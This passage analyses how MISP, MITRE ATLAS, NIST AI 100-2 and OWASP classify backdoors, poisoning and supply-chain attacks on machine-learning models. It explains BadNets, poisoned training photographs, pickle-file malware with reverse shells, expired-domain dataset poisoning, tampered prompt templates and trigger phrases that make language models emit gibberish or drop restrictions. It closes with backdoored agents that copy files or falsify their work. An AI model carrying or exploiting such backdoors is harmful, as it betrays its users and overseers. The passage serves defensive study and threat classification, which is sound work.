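Other organisations could also use the list. MISP (2019), an open-source platform for sharing information about cyberattacks, added it to its public collection of classifications in December, about a month after Microsoft and Harvard published it. According to *MISP taxonomy format* (Dulaunoy and Iklody, 2025), the platform's users apply such classifications to security events, threats and suspicious activity with "machine tags", short labels that software can read.

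A MISP tag has a namespace for the classification, a predicate for a category within it, and usually a value. For a backdoor, these are `failure-mode-in-machine-learning`, `intentionally-motivated-failures-summary` and `10-backdoor-ML`. If a bank's security team discovers a backdoored model, it can attach this tag to its report, and other organisations can find the report by searching for the tag. Poisoning and supply-chain attacks have their own tags, so security data shared with these tags separates the attacks as Microsoft's list does.

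The conversion to tags introduced some errors. The tag for software bugs is numbered 10, the same as the tag for backdoors, although software bugs are row 11 in the original list. The tag for adversarial examples in the physical world has the description meant for reprogramming a model.

MISP took its descriptions from the summary table and added the answer about access to each one as a full sentence. According to the backdoor tag's description, a malicious provider is responsible and the attack violates traditional notions of access. The description omits the comment that this may depend on the contract. If the bank's backdoor came from poisoned documents on a public website, both statements would be false. The poisoning tag would be correct that nobody had violated any access rules, but other organisations would not learn from it that the model had a trigger.

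## The model supply chain in MITRE's attack matrix

Each attack in Microsoft's 2019 list has its own row. In October 2020, Microsoft and MITRE released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a table that breaks attacks into steps, so one attack can span several cells. MITRE still maintains it under the name ATLAS. For several years ATLAS had an entry named after backdoors, but that entry now covers almost any tampering with a model.

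### Steps instead of kinds

The matrix copies the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of the methods that intruders use against corporate networks. Each column is a "tactic", a goal the intruder has at that stage, such as getting into the network or copying data out of it. The entries in a column are "techniques" for achieving that goal. If a thief tricks an employee into revealing a password, logs in with it and copies the customer database, an analyst using ATT&CK records the trick, the login and the copying as separate techniques. A taxonomy would need one heading for the whole attack, perhaps "data theft".

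Microsoft and MITRE chose this template because security analysts already knew it, according to the project's front page, MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2020). They don't seem to have worried much about the difference between a matrix and a taxonomy. In VentureBeat's *Microsoft and MITRE release framework to help fend off adversarial AI attacks*, Mikel Rodriguez of MITRE said the framework would provide "a common language or taxonomy". But he also wanted analysts to think about how vulnerabilities work together, which is easier with a matrix.

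The original release of MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* explains two differences from ATT&CK. The columns refer to the machine-learning part of a network, so "persistence" means keeping a foothold there. The matrix also lists ordinary hacking, such as phishing and the use of stolen accounts, alongside attacks on models, such as data poisoning, because real attackers had used either or both.

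### Backdoors in the 2020 release

Microsoft credited 11 organisations besides itself and MITRE. The project's front page lists contributors from ten of them, including IBM, NVIDIA, Bosch, Airbus and the University of Toronto. The eleventh was probably PricewaterhouseCoopers, which Two Six Labs, another partner, included in its list of participants. The front page groups people by employer rather than by entry, so it is not known who wrote the backdoor entries. Siva Kumar and Jeffrey Snover, who co-wrote Microsoft's 2019 list, were among the contributors.

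The release had an entry called "Pre-Trained ML Model with Backdoor". Among the ways of getting initial access, such as phishing, MITRE describes compromising "portions of the ML supply chain", which could mean graphics processors, data and its labels, software or the model itself. This seems to be the entry's description, since no other description in the release fits its name. If so, the entry was named after backdoored models but covered every kind of supply-chain compromise.

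The backdoored model also appears at later stages of the matrix. An attacker can keep access to a system by using an "unsafe" model, one that has an unintended effect when run. Judging by the order of the entries, model poisoning and data poisoning were both in the evasion column. Model poisoning meant training a model that performs well but makes errors when its input contains the attacker's trigger. Data poisoning meant altering data or labels to embed a weakness that a trigger would later activate.

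Both definitions therefore assumed a trigger. They left no obvious place for Shafahi and colleagues' poisoned frog images, which made a network misclassify one unaltered photograph, or for poisoning that only makes a model worse. NIST's 2019 draft had the opposite problem because it included several forms of poisoning but no trigger. The matrix also broadened "evasion" to include exploiting a backdoor, whereas an evasion attacker in the Berkeley scheme leaves the model unchanged.

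### From "Backdoor ML Model" to "Manipulate AI Model"

In spring 2021, MITRE, Microsoft and several new partners, including McAfee and Palo Alto Networks, released a second version under the name ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). Its entries have identification numbers, so readers can follow them when their names change.

In March 2022, MITRE's entry T0018, "Backdoor ML Model", described a model that performs as expected under typical conditions but produces the attacker's desired output when the input contains a trigger. This definition is close to the one in BadNets and doesn't depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor. Unlike Microsoft's 2019 row, it didn't require a malicious provider. Supply-chain compromise and data poisoning had separate entries, T0010 and T0020.

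T0018 is now called "Manipulate AI Model". MITRE probably renamed it in April 2025. The threat-sharing platform MISP keeps a copy of the ATLAS data, and an update that added MITRE's new entries from March 2025 left T0018 unchanged. On 9 April, MITRE created a sub-technique for malware in model files, which the old name would not have covered. MITRE does not appear to have explained the new name, but a plausible reason is that it was chosen to cover malware.

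MITRE changed the definition of T0018 more than its name. It had previously defined the entry by what the model does, but a version of *Manipulate AI Model* from after the renaming defines it by what the attacker changes. In that version, an attacker may change a model's weights, modify its architecture or embed malware. Editing the weights to ruin a model's accuracy would fit the new entry but not the old one. RAND's *Model Manipulation* describes a similarly broad threat, covering changes to weights, architecture, configuration and the environment in which a model runs.

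Another revision, in July 2026, restored part of the original idea. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) adds that a manipulated model may behave normally and become malicious "only for selected inputs, contexts, or deployment conditions". This describes a backdoor without using the word, but a model can count as manipulated without having one.

MITRE revised its data poisoning entry in the same release. The older version, "Poison Training Data", described a weakness that a trigger activates later, as it had in 2020. The entry is now called "Training Data Poisoning", and a backdoor is only one of its possible results, along with targeted errors, biased or unsafe behaviour and poor performance. It now also covers attacks without a trigger, such as the one in *Poison Frogs!*.

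### The current entries

The table lists the entries most relevant to backdoors as of July 2026. "Resource development" covers what an attacker prepares before approaching the victim, and "AI attack staging" covers tailoring an attack to a model.

| Entry | Column | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| AI Supply Chain Compromise (T0010) | Initial access | Gets into a system through the hardware, software, data, model or other AI component it depends on |
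| Its sub-technique Data (T0010.002) | Initial access | Compromises a public dataset, or the labels that an outside service produces |
| Its sub-technique Model (T0010.003) | Initial access | Compromises a model that the victim downloads, usually for fine-tuning |
| Manipulate AI Model (T0018) | AI attack staging, persistence | Changes a model or the components packaged with it |
| Its sub-technique Poison AI Model (T0018.000) | AI attack staging, persistence | Changes the weights, either directly or by interfering with training |
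| Training Data Poisoning (T0020) | Persistence | Adds, removes or alters training examples, labels or feedback |
| Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models (T0115.001) | Resource development | Posts a harmful model where victims may download it |
| Insert Backdoor Trigger (T0043.004) | AI attack staging | Adds a trigger to the model's input during use |

Until July 2026, ATLAS had separate entries for publishing poisoned models (T0058) and poisoned datasets (T0019). MITRE has replaced them with a single technique with sub-techniques for datasets, models and the tools that AI agents use.

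### Two backdoors, step by step

An attacker could train the BadNets road-sign network, post it in a public repository, and wait for a Swedish company to download and fine-tune it. Somebody could later try to trigger the backdoor by putting a yellow sticker on a stop sign. In Chen and colleagues' sunglasses attack, a face-recognition company would train the network itself, using photographs labeled by an outside firm. A dishonest worker at that firm could add 57 pictures of people in sunglasses, labeled with a false name.

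| What happens | Downloaded BadNet | Sunglasses backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker prepares a model | Poison AI Model | – |
| The attacker makes it available | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models | – |
| The victim takes in the harmful component | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data |
| The weakness stays in the victim's system | Poison AI Model | Training Data Poisoning |
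| Somebody presents the trigger | Insert Backdoor Trigger | Insert Backdoor Trigger |
| The trigger reaches the camera | Physical Environment Access | Physical Environment Access |
| The model gives the wrong answer | Evade AI Model | Evade AI Model |

The two attacks differ until the model is in use, after which they are identical. Both are forms of supply-chain compromise, but they fall under different sub-techniques. The upper part of the table shows how the attacker planted the backdoor and the lower part shows how it works, so the matrix nearly separates means from goal.

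The steps need not follow the order of the columns. The BadNets attacker starts by poisoning the model, which falls under AI attack staging, the thirteenth of the 16 columns. Poison AI Model appears twice in the table because MITRE lists it under both staging and persistence.

Some choices in this exercise are debatable. An analyst might add Training Data Poisoning to the BadNets attack because the attacker also used false training examples, but those examples never entered the Swedish company's data, so searching for them there would waste time. In the sunglasses attack, the victim trains the model without knowing that the data is poisoned. Insert Backdoor Trigger is meant for use with Poison AI Model, whose definition includes training a model on poisoned data, so one analyst might record both poisoning entries and another only one.

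Outsourced training, the main scenario in BadNets, is harder to place. ATLAS has supply-chain sub-techniques for hardware, software, data, models, container registries (stores of packaged software) and agent tools, but none for a firm that trains a model to order. The Model sub-technique is the closest, but it describes open-source models that the victim downloads. The 2020 release also had an entry for trusted relationships, such as those with contractors who manage a company's computers. That entry covered attackers who exploit a contractor's access, whereas a dishonest training firm needs no access to the customer's network. Microsoft's 2019 list had a row for dishonest training firms.

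### Points of defence

A defender can stop an attack by blocking any step it depends on. The 2020 release recommended no defences, but MITRE has since added a list of mitigations, most of the relevant ones in April 2023. The Swedish company could verify the model file's checksum before loading it, test the model for triggers, and try to clean or filter images before the network classifies them. The face-recognition company should examine the photographs and labels that came from outside, since it would gain nothing from verifying a model it had trained itself. It could also test its finished network.

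A checksum doesn't help when the attacker supplied it, and testing for an unknown trigger is difficult. But writing out the steps at least shows an analyst that verifying the file can help only against the BadNet, examining the data can help only against the sunglasses attack, and testing the finished network could catch either.

The matrix also makes it easier to distinguish an ordinary backdoor from targeted poisoning. Both may include Training Data Poisoning, but only the backdoor includes Insert Backdoor Trigger. The distinction is less clear for natural triggers, such as a review that mentions Ed Wood or a file path that happens to contain the word "anthropic". The attacker doesn't insert these, so an analyst who followed the definitions strictly would leave that step out. MITRE also lists Insert Backdoor Trigger as applying only to "predictive AI", such as classifiers, and not to generative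 AI. The matrix therefore has no trigger entry meant for a secret phrase that makes a language model produce gibberish, although its poisoning entries cover language models too.

### The missing entry

ATLAS no longer has a single entry for a backdoor attack. A search for "backdoor" returns the trigger entry, a sentence under architecture changes, another under data poisoning, and a recommendation to test models for triggers, but none of these describes the whole attack. An incident responder whose neural network misreads signs with stickers on them would need to suspect a backdoor already to look for the steps that led to it.

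The renaming also makes old and new reports hard to compare. A 2023 report that cites T0018 refers to a model with a trigger, but a report from late 2026 that cites it may refer to a trigger, a model made generally worse, or a file that runs malware. A researcher who wants to count backdoor attacks over time would have to read the reports rather than count citations of T0018. The sub-techniques help, but Poison AI Model still combines backdoors with attacks that aim for poor performance.

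The parent entry is still useful to someone deciding whether to trust a model file, because the initial problem is the same whatever the file contains: a stranger may have altered it. The next step depends heavily on the kind of alteration.

### Malware in the file and triggers in the weights

A model file can contain code as well as weights. Many developers save models in Python's pickle format, and loading a pickle file can run commands that its author put there. The 2020 matrix gave this as an example of an unsafe model. MITRE now calls it "Embed Malware" (T0018.002) and notes that the model may otherwise work as expected.

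HiddenLayer's *Machine Learning Threat Roundup* describes two such files, submitted about six minutes apart on 17 November 2022. Each contained a command to open a reverse shell, a connection through which a person elsewhere can run commands on the victim's machine. One connected to the same computer it ran on, and the other to an address on a private network. Neither address would have let an attacker control a stranger's computer over the internet, so the files look more like tests than parts of a live attack.

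People may call both this malware and a BadNet "backdoors", and both can arrive in a model that performs well. The malware runs when somebody loads the file and attacks the computer. It needs no trigger in the model's input, and the model's answers may all be correct. A BadNet runs no hidden commands when it is loaded, and the harm comes from its answers to inputs that contain the trigger.

They also need different remedies. A scanner can look for unsafe commands in a pickle file, as MITRE recommends, but it would find none in a BadNet. Copying the weights into a format that can't hold commands removes the malware but leaves a learned backdoor intact. Fine-tuning may weaken a learned backdoor, but it doesn't protect against malware, which runs before fine-tuning starts.

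Some attacks use both a model's trained weights and separate code. Geigel's 2013 trojan stored its payload in trained weights but needed modified code to run it. The agents in Hu and colleagues' 2026 experiments learned to download and run an attacker's program, so the weights themselves led to an attack on the computer.

In July 2026, MITRE added another intermediate case, "Modify Prompt Construction Logic" (T0018.003). Some files package a language model's weights with a template that arranges the text the model receives. An attacker can change the template to add hidden instructions, and could make it add them only when the user's message contains a certain phrase. To the user, this would look exactly like a learned backdoor, but replacing the template would remove it because the weights are clean.

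### Which steps attackers have used

Since September 2025, ATLAS has recorded how strong the evidence is for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" means a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

| Level in July 2026 | Entries |
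|---|---|
| Realized | AI Supply Chain Compromise, including Data and Model; Manipulate AI Model; Embed Malware; Training Data Poisoning; Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models |
| Demonstrated | Poison AI Model; Modify AI Model Architecture; Modify Prompt Construction Logic; Insert Backdoor Trigger; Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets |
| Feasible | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Hardware |

MITRE's sub-techniques don't support the conclusion that criminals are already spreading models with learned backdoors, though the parent entries alone could suggest it. Embed Malware is the only part of Manipulate AI Model that MITRE marks as realized, so it is probably the reason for the parent's mark. The entries for compromised and published models also cover malware, so their marks are not evidence of learned triggers either. MITRE marks the two steps most specific to a learned backdoor, poisoning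 the weights and inserting the trigger, as demonstrated only.

MITRE marks data poisoning as realized, but its definition covers much more than backdoors. One of its case studies, "VirusTotal Poisoning", concerns a service where people share suspicious files. McAfee researchers noticed a surge of samples from one ransomware family. Someone had altered the samples with a program that rewrites code, and they would not always run, but they still counted as members of that family. MITRE does not mention a trigger in its summary of the case.

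Attackers have also used the software supply chain. MITRE cites an incident in late December 2022, when malicious software entered test versions of PyTorch, a deep-learning framework, through a component it depended on. The same route could deliver the tampered loss code that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov designed, which would plant a learned backdoor in every model trained with it. MITRE does not present the PyTorch incident as an attack of that kind.

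MITRE marks both the publishing of poisoned datasets and one way of doing it, through expired web addresses, as demonstrated only. Large image collections are often lists of web addresses, and some of the sites' owners eventually let their registrations lapse. An attacker can buy an expired address and replace the original picture with a poisoned one, so anyone who downloads the collection later gets the attacker's version.

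The absence of a "Realized" mark is weak evidence that nobody has used a learned backdoor. The marks show what investigators have been able to confirm, and malware is probably easier to confirm. It leaves commands in a file and connections in a network log, which investigators know how to find. A learned backdoor leaves neither, and a victim might mistake the wrong answer for an ordinary model error.

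### The supply chain as a place and as a step

In the same month that Microsoft and MITRE released their matrix, Herpig (2020) published *Understanding the Security Implications of the Machine-Learning Supply Chain*, a policy paper for the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (now called interface). The paper defines the supply chain as the data, tools, services, software and hardware needed to develop a model. The chain runs from data collection to a model that is ready for use, and continues if the model keeps learning from new data.

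This chain has roughly the same components as MITRE's. In the matrix, compromising the supply chain is the step that gets the attacker in, whereas Herpig treats the chain as a series of places where attacks can happen. Herpig lays it over a diagram of known attacks to show the stages at which poisoning, data theft and backdoors can each occur. An attack on outsourced training is easier to place in Herpig's scheme, because training is one of the chain's two main segments and the chain also includes outside platforms and services. Herpig's recommendations to governments and companies include a catalogue of security criteria that such service providers would have to meet.

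## NIST's taxonomy from 2023 to 2025: where backdoors and the supply chain sit

In March 2023, NIST published a public draft of a new taxonomy, NIST AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023). The report is voluntary guidance and, unlike the 2019 draft it replaced, has a heading for backdoors. NIST took comments until the end of September, published the final version in January 2024 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), and released a new edition in March 2025 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

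Like the Berkeley group, NIST sorts attacks by the security property they violate: availability, integrity or privacy. It also lists what the attacker has to control. Since 2024 it has treated predictive AI, such as a road-sign classifier, separately from generative AI, such as a chatbot. For generative AI, the 2025 edition adds misuse, in which an attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on a system's output.

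### Four kinds of poisoning

The 2023 draft divided poisoning into four kinds, and the later editions kept them. The table gives the 2025 edition's definitions, which apply to predictive AI.

| Kind of poisoning | What it does | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Makes the model worse on all inputs | Part of the training data |
| Targeted | Changes the model's answer on a small number of chosen inputs | Part of the training data |
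| Backdoor | Makes the model misclassify inputs that contain a trigger | Training data and the inputs at use, or the source code |
| Model | Changes the trained model directly to add malicious functions | The model's parameters |

Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities, including the four in the table. The fifth is the ability to query the model. The sixth, "label limit", is actually a restriction, because the attacker cannot choose the labels of the poisoned examples.

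Control of the source code includes changes to outside libraries and to the random number generator, so it would cover Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's tampered loss code and the rigged random numbers in Goldwasser and colleagues' paper. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform that runs a model to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies. Their report would therefore probably exclude the backdoors that Costales and colleagues put into a computer's memory and those that Clements and Lao put into a chip.

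NIST's taxonomy defines availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning by their effects, but it defines model poisoning by the method of attack. The list may mix the two because model poisoning was added to an earlier framework. Vassilev and colleagues say that a framework by Cinà and colleagues, which had only the three types defined by effect, inspired their classification. Vassilev and colleagues also write that model poisoning can result in either a targeted or a backdoor attack, so it overlaps with two of the other types.

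Model poisoning and backdoor poisoning overlap in the taxonomy. It discusses the Purdue attack, in which Liu and colleagues retrained a published network to respond to a logo, under model poisoning, but it discusses backdoors in a model's architecture under backdoor poisoning. Both attacks have a trigger, and in both the attacker alters the model without needing the victim's training data. The taxonomy also places BadNets under backdoor poisoning, as the first attack of its kind, but describes only the pictures with a small patch and a false label and omits the hand-amplified weights in the Swedish test.

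The 2025 edition defines "model poisoning" in several ways. In the main text, the attacker "controls the model and its parameters" or directly modifies the trained model. One glossary entry defines it by control of the model, while another gives it as an example of "modifying the training process itself". Downloading a trained network and editing its weights fits the main text's definition, but conflicts with the glossary's statement that every poisoning attack happens during the training stage.

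### Triggers and trojans

The definition of backdoor poisoning is more consistent. It depends on a "backdoor pattern", NIST's term for a trigger, and Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. This requirement clearly separates them from targeted poisoning. It works less well for natural triggers such as the name Ed Wood, because the attacker doesn't need to control the inputs once the model is in use. An analyst could argue for classifying the Ed Wood backdoor as targeted poisoning, where NIST puts Jagielski and colleagues' subpopulation attack.

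The glossary also defines "trojan" as a malicious modification to a model that changes what the model does when the attacker gives a signal. It then adds that people may use the word interchangeably with "backdoor pattern", but a trojan is a change to the model, while a backdoor pattern is the signal in the input, such as the yellow sticker on the sign. The 2019 draft had neither term, so even this confused entry is some progress, but engineers could cite it whether they were searching a network or a set of photographs for a "trojan".

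Another change in wording made the integrity category fit backdoors better. In the 2024 edition, an attack on integrity resulted in incorrect predictions. In the 2025 edition, the predictions must also "align with the adversary's objective", and a backdoor attacker nearly always wants a particular error. The new definition of availability fits poisoning less well, because it concerns whether users can get timely and reliable access to a system, and a classifier that has become too inaccurate to be useful may still answer every query immediately.

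### The index

The 2025 edition opens with an index that gives attacks identification numbers beginning with NISTAML. In *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, slides for a spring forum, Vassilev (2025) explains that the index lets people refer to attacks precisely and should help companies build products that check compliance. The table shows the poisoning entries.

| Class | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
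|---|---|---|
| Availability violations (.01) | Model poisoning (.011), clean-label poisoning (.012), data poisoning (.013) | Data poisoning (.013) |
| Integrity violations (.02) | Clean-label poisoning (.012), clean-label backdoor (.021), backdoor poisoning (.023), targeted poisoning (.024), model poisoning (.026) | Data poisoning (.013), backdoor poisoning (.023), targeted poisoning (.024) |
| Privacy compromises (.03) | – | Backdoor poisoning (.023), training data attacks (.037) |
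| Misuse violations (.04) | Not a class here | – |
| Supply chain attacks (.05) | Model poisoning (.051) | Model poisoning (.051) |

NIST's report gives clean-label backdoors a separate number from backdoor poisoning but covers the two in one section. A clean-label backdoor, such as the one Turner and colleagues planted with correctly labelled images of birds, meets both definitions.

The supply chain class describes how an attack arrives, while the other classes name a property the attacker violates (availability, integrity or privacy) or a goal (misuse). Every supply chain attack therefore also fits another class, so the only one listed, model poisoning, has to appear elsewhere in the index. For predictive AI, model poisoning is numbered .011 if it makes the model unusable, .026 if it makes the model give the attacker's answers, and .051 if it came from a supplier.

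The report's diagrams link each attack to the property it violates and the capability it needs, which comes close to recording goals and means separately. The index groups attacks only by property, with the supply chain as an extra heading.

### Attacks with more than one purpose

Sorting attacks by the property they violate works well when an attack does one kind of damage, but a backdoor can attach a hidden condition to almost any behaviour. The backdoored road-sign network gives wrong answers, which violates integrity. The language model that Pallakonda and colleagues trained to upload passwords violates its user's privacy. In both cases the attacker used false training examples to teach the model a hidden rule, and the same inspection methods might find it.

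NIST lists backdoor poisoning under both integrity and privacy for generative AI, so an analyst can file the password theft under either. But the number is .023 in both places, so a report that cites only the number doesn't show which property the attacker violated. Anyone who counted incidents by their first digits would count the password theft as an integrity violation. Model poisoning has several numbers, which do show the property, but a search for .026 would miss the same technique filed under .011 or .051.

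The index has no suitable entry for some purposes. Vassilev and colleagues describe a backdoor in which a secret word or phrase acts as a universal jailbreak, which removes a chatbot's restrictions on any subject. In their terms this is misuse, but the index lists only prompt injection under misuse.

The gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents is even harder to classify. The model produces nonsense after a certain phrase, which makes it useless to anyone who types that phrase. This suggests an availability attack, and the only poisoning entry under availability for generative AI is data poisoning (.013). Under the glossary's definition, the trigger phrase makes it a backdoor (.023). Yet in the section on generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues give "degenerate outputs" in response to a trigger word as an example of targeted poisoning (.024). Careful analysts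 could therefore put the same model under any of the three entries.

The supply-chain class is useful despite its odd position. A company that discovers someone has replaced a model it downloaded may not know for weeks what the new one does. Until then, it can't choose between .011 and .026, but it can use .051.

### The supply chain in the 2024 and 2025 editions

The 2023 draft had no section on the supply chain, though its definition of model poisoning already mentioned suppliers who add malicious code to a model. The 2024 edition added a supply chain section of about a page to the part on generative AI, with separate headings for deserialization, poisoning and mitigations.

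Deserialization turns a saved file back into a working model, and an infected pickle file runs its commands during this step. Vassilev and colleagues warned in 2024 that several other common formats have the same weakness, and that security specialists usually treat it as critical. They recommended scanning model files regularly and using safer formats such as safetensors, which stores weights without commands.

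The 2025 edition drops the deserialization heading and the recommendation of safetensors, and it gives data poisoning and model poisoning their own headings. It makes a corresponding change to the list of what an attacker of generative AI can control. The 2024 list included the source code, with the example of a harmless model wrapped in malicious code. The 2025 list replaces source code with the model, and its examples are a public fine-tuning service and weights that anyone can download.

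NIST does not appear to have given a reason for this change. Its bulletin on the new edition said NIST had updated and restructured the section on generative AI to reflect recent developments and how businesses use the technology. The changes listed in Nextgov/FCW's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) include an overview of how generative models learn, open problems and the index, but not deserialization.

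The 2025 text offers a general principle that would explain it. Vassilev and colleagues write that AI inherits many weaknesses of ordinary software and that all of these supply-chain risks matter, but their report covers attacks that exploit the "specific statistical and data-based properties of ML systems". This would include a backdoor in the weights, which exists only because a network can learn one, but not a pickle file that opens a connection to an attacker's computer, since the file would do so even if it contained no model.

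This explanation is probably right but incomplete, because the 2024 edition also left attacks on platforms to traditional cybersecurity, yet it still had a heading for deserialization. Vassilev was still presenting the subject in 2025. One slide, headed "model delivery attacks", lists the same formats and the same two published vulnerabilities as the 2024 edition. On an earlier slide, he says that other standards address security flaws in the platforms that run AI, and refers to NIST's guidance on secure software development. NIST therefore seems to have removed the topic because it thought another document should cover it, not because it thought the danger had passed.

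MITRE did the opposite within weeks, when it added an entry for malware in model files to its ATLAS matrix. An infected pickle file therefore has an entry in ATLAS but none of its own in NIST's index.

NIST's wording still partly mixes malicious code with model poisoning. Its 2025 definition of supply-chain model poisoning refers to suppliers' models or components that "are poisoned with malicious code", but a BadNet contains no added code. In the example that follows the definition, the Dropout Attack, the attacker manipulates the random choices made during training so that the model does badly on certain classes. This attack need not leave any added code in the finished model either.

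The supply-chain section and the index also differ on poisoned data. The section covers it at some length, including how an attacker can buy expired web addresses that appear in a public dataset. The index lists only model poisoning under the supply chain, so a developer who has scraped poisoned pages will find the right advice in the section but no supply-chain number for the attack.

Vassilev and colleagues express more concern about backdoors in the 2025 edition than in its predecessor's short section on them. They cite research in which backdoors in pretrained models survived fine-tuning and even safety training, and point out that nobody can audit a model's weights the way programmers audit open-source software. They recommend treating models as untrusted components and designing applications so that a model under an attacker's control can do little harm.

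NIST's taxonomy also cites Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoors, but calls them "information-theoretically" undetectable, which would mean that no amount of computing power could find them. The proofs show only that no efficient algorithm can find them.

### Three backdoors in the 2025 edition

Three attacks illustrate the choices. The road-sign company might receive a BadNet from the firm it hired to train its network. A face-recognition company might train its own network on a set of photographs that includes Chen and colleagues' pictures of strangers in sunglasses. Or a developer might download a network whose weights an attacker has edited by hand to respond to a trigger.

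| Case | Closest entry | Other entries that fit |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet from a contractor | Backdoor poisoning (.023) | Supply-chain model poisoning (.051); model poisoning (.026) if the contractor set the weights |
| Sunglasses backdoor | Backdoor poisoning (.023) | Supply chain attacks (.05), if an outside firm supplied the photographs |
| Hand-edited download | Model poisoning (.026) | Supply-chain model poisoning (.051); backdoor poisoning (.023) |

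The contractor's BadNet fits backdoor poisoning because it has a trigger, and Vassilev and colleagues say that an attacker can plant a backdoor through the source code when a customer outsources training. This is an improvement on the 2019 draft, which had no category for a dishonest trainer. But the contractor also supplies a poisoned model, which matches the definition of .051 except for the words about malicious code. If the contractor set some of the weights by hand, .026 fits as well. Vassilev and colleagues do not rank these numbers or say whether an analyst should use one or all of them.

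The sunglasses attack is the simplest to classify. The attacker controls some of the training data and later puts on the glasses, as the definition requires. The labels are false, so it is not a clean-label backdoor. The only doubt is about the supply chain. If a labelling firm slipped in the pictures, the attack came through a supplier, but the supply-chain class has no entry for data, so the analyst would have to cite the whole class.

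Model poisoning (.026) is the natural choice for the hand-edited network because the attacker changed a trained model directly. Since the developer downloaded the network, .051 is just as accurate and more informative. The glossary also supports backdoor poisoning (.023), which it defines as any poisoning attack that makes a model do what the attacker wants when a pattern appears, whatever the means. Applied strictly, the rule that poisoning happens during training would exclude .023, but it would also exclude .026 and .051.

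The choice of number affects which advice a reader finds. Under backdoor poisoning, Vassilev and colleagues describe ways to clean the training data, reconstruct a trigger, inspect a finished model and repair it. Under model poisoning, most of the advice is about federated learning, in which many users train a shared model and a central server has to reject malicious updates. A developer who has downloaded a single model file can't use that advice and has to follow a cross-reference back to the section on backdoors. In the part of the report on predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues call robustness against supply-chain model poisoning a "critical open problem".

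Even the section with more defences includes warnings about their limits. Most were designed for image classifiers with a fixed trigger. One inspection method requires the defender to train thousands of other models for comparison. Khaddaj and colleagues, whom Vassilev and colleagues cite, showed that a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a natural feature of the data without some assumption about the attack. Vassilev told Nextgov/FCW that attacks on AI are currently more numerous and more powerful than the available defences.

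The 2025 edition also adds a section on real-world poisoning, which covers Microsoft's chatbot Tay, altered ransomware samples on VirusTotal, and several campaigns in which attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. All three systems kept learning from new data after their release. Vassilev and colleagues mention no trigger in any of these cases, so the section is evidence that outsiders poison models, but not that anyone has used a backdoor outside research.

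### OWASP's list and NIST's 2026 draft

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, drafted a Machine Learning Security Top 10 in 2023. It has no heading for backdoors. It lists data poisoning, supply-chain attacks, transfer learning attacks and model poisoning (manipulating the model's parameters) separately, so it sorts these attacks mainly by how they are carried out. The sunglasses backdoor belongs under data poisoning and the hand-edited network under model poisoning, but a downloaded BadNet that the user fine-tunes could go under the supply chain or transfer learning. An engineer can tell from this list more quickly than from NIST's index whether to examine the data or the weights, but would not learn from the headings that a model may pass every ordinary test and still contain a backdoor.

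On 9 November 2026, NIST published a draft of the next version, Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), under a new number, SP 2400-102, with comments open until 18 December. NIST (2026) describes it as a report on "Super Intelligence (SI)" that focuses on agentic systems, which carry out tasks by themselves. The draft adds a separate index of attacks on these systems. It still classifies attacks by the stage of a model's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In its announcement, NIST mentions no change to where backdoors or the supply chain sit.

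Agents will make it harder to classify a backdoor by a single property that it violates. The program that Hu and colleagues' agents downloaded could copy private files, falsify the agents' work or shut down the machine, depending on what the attacker had put on the website that day.
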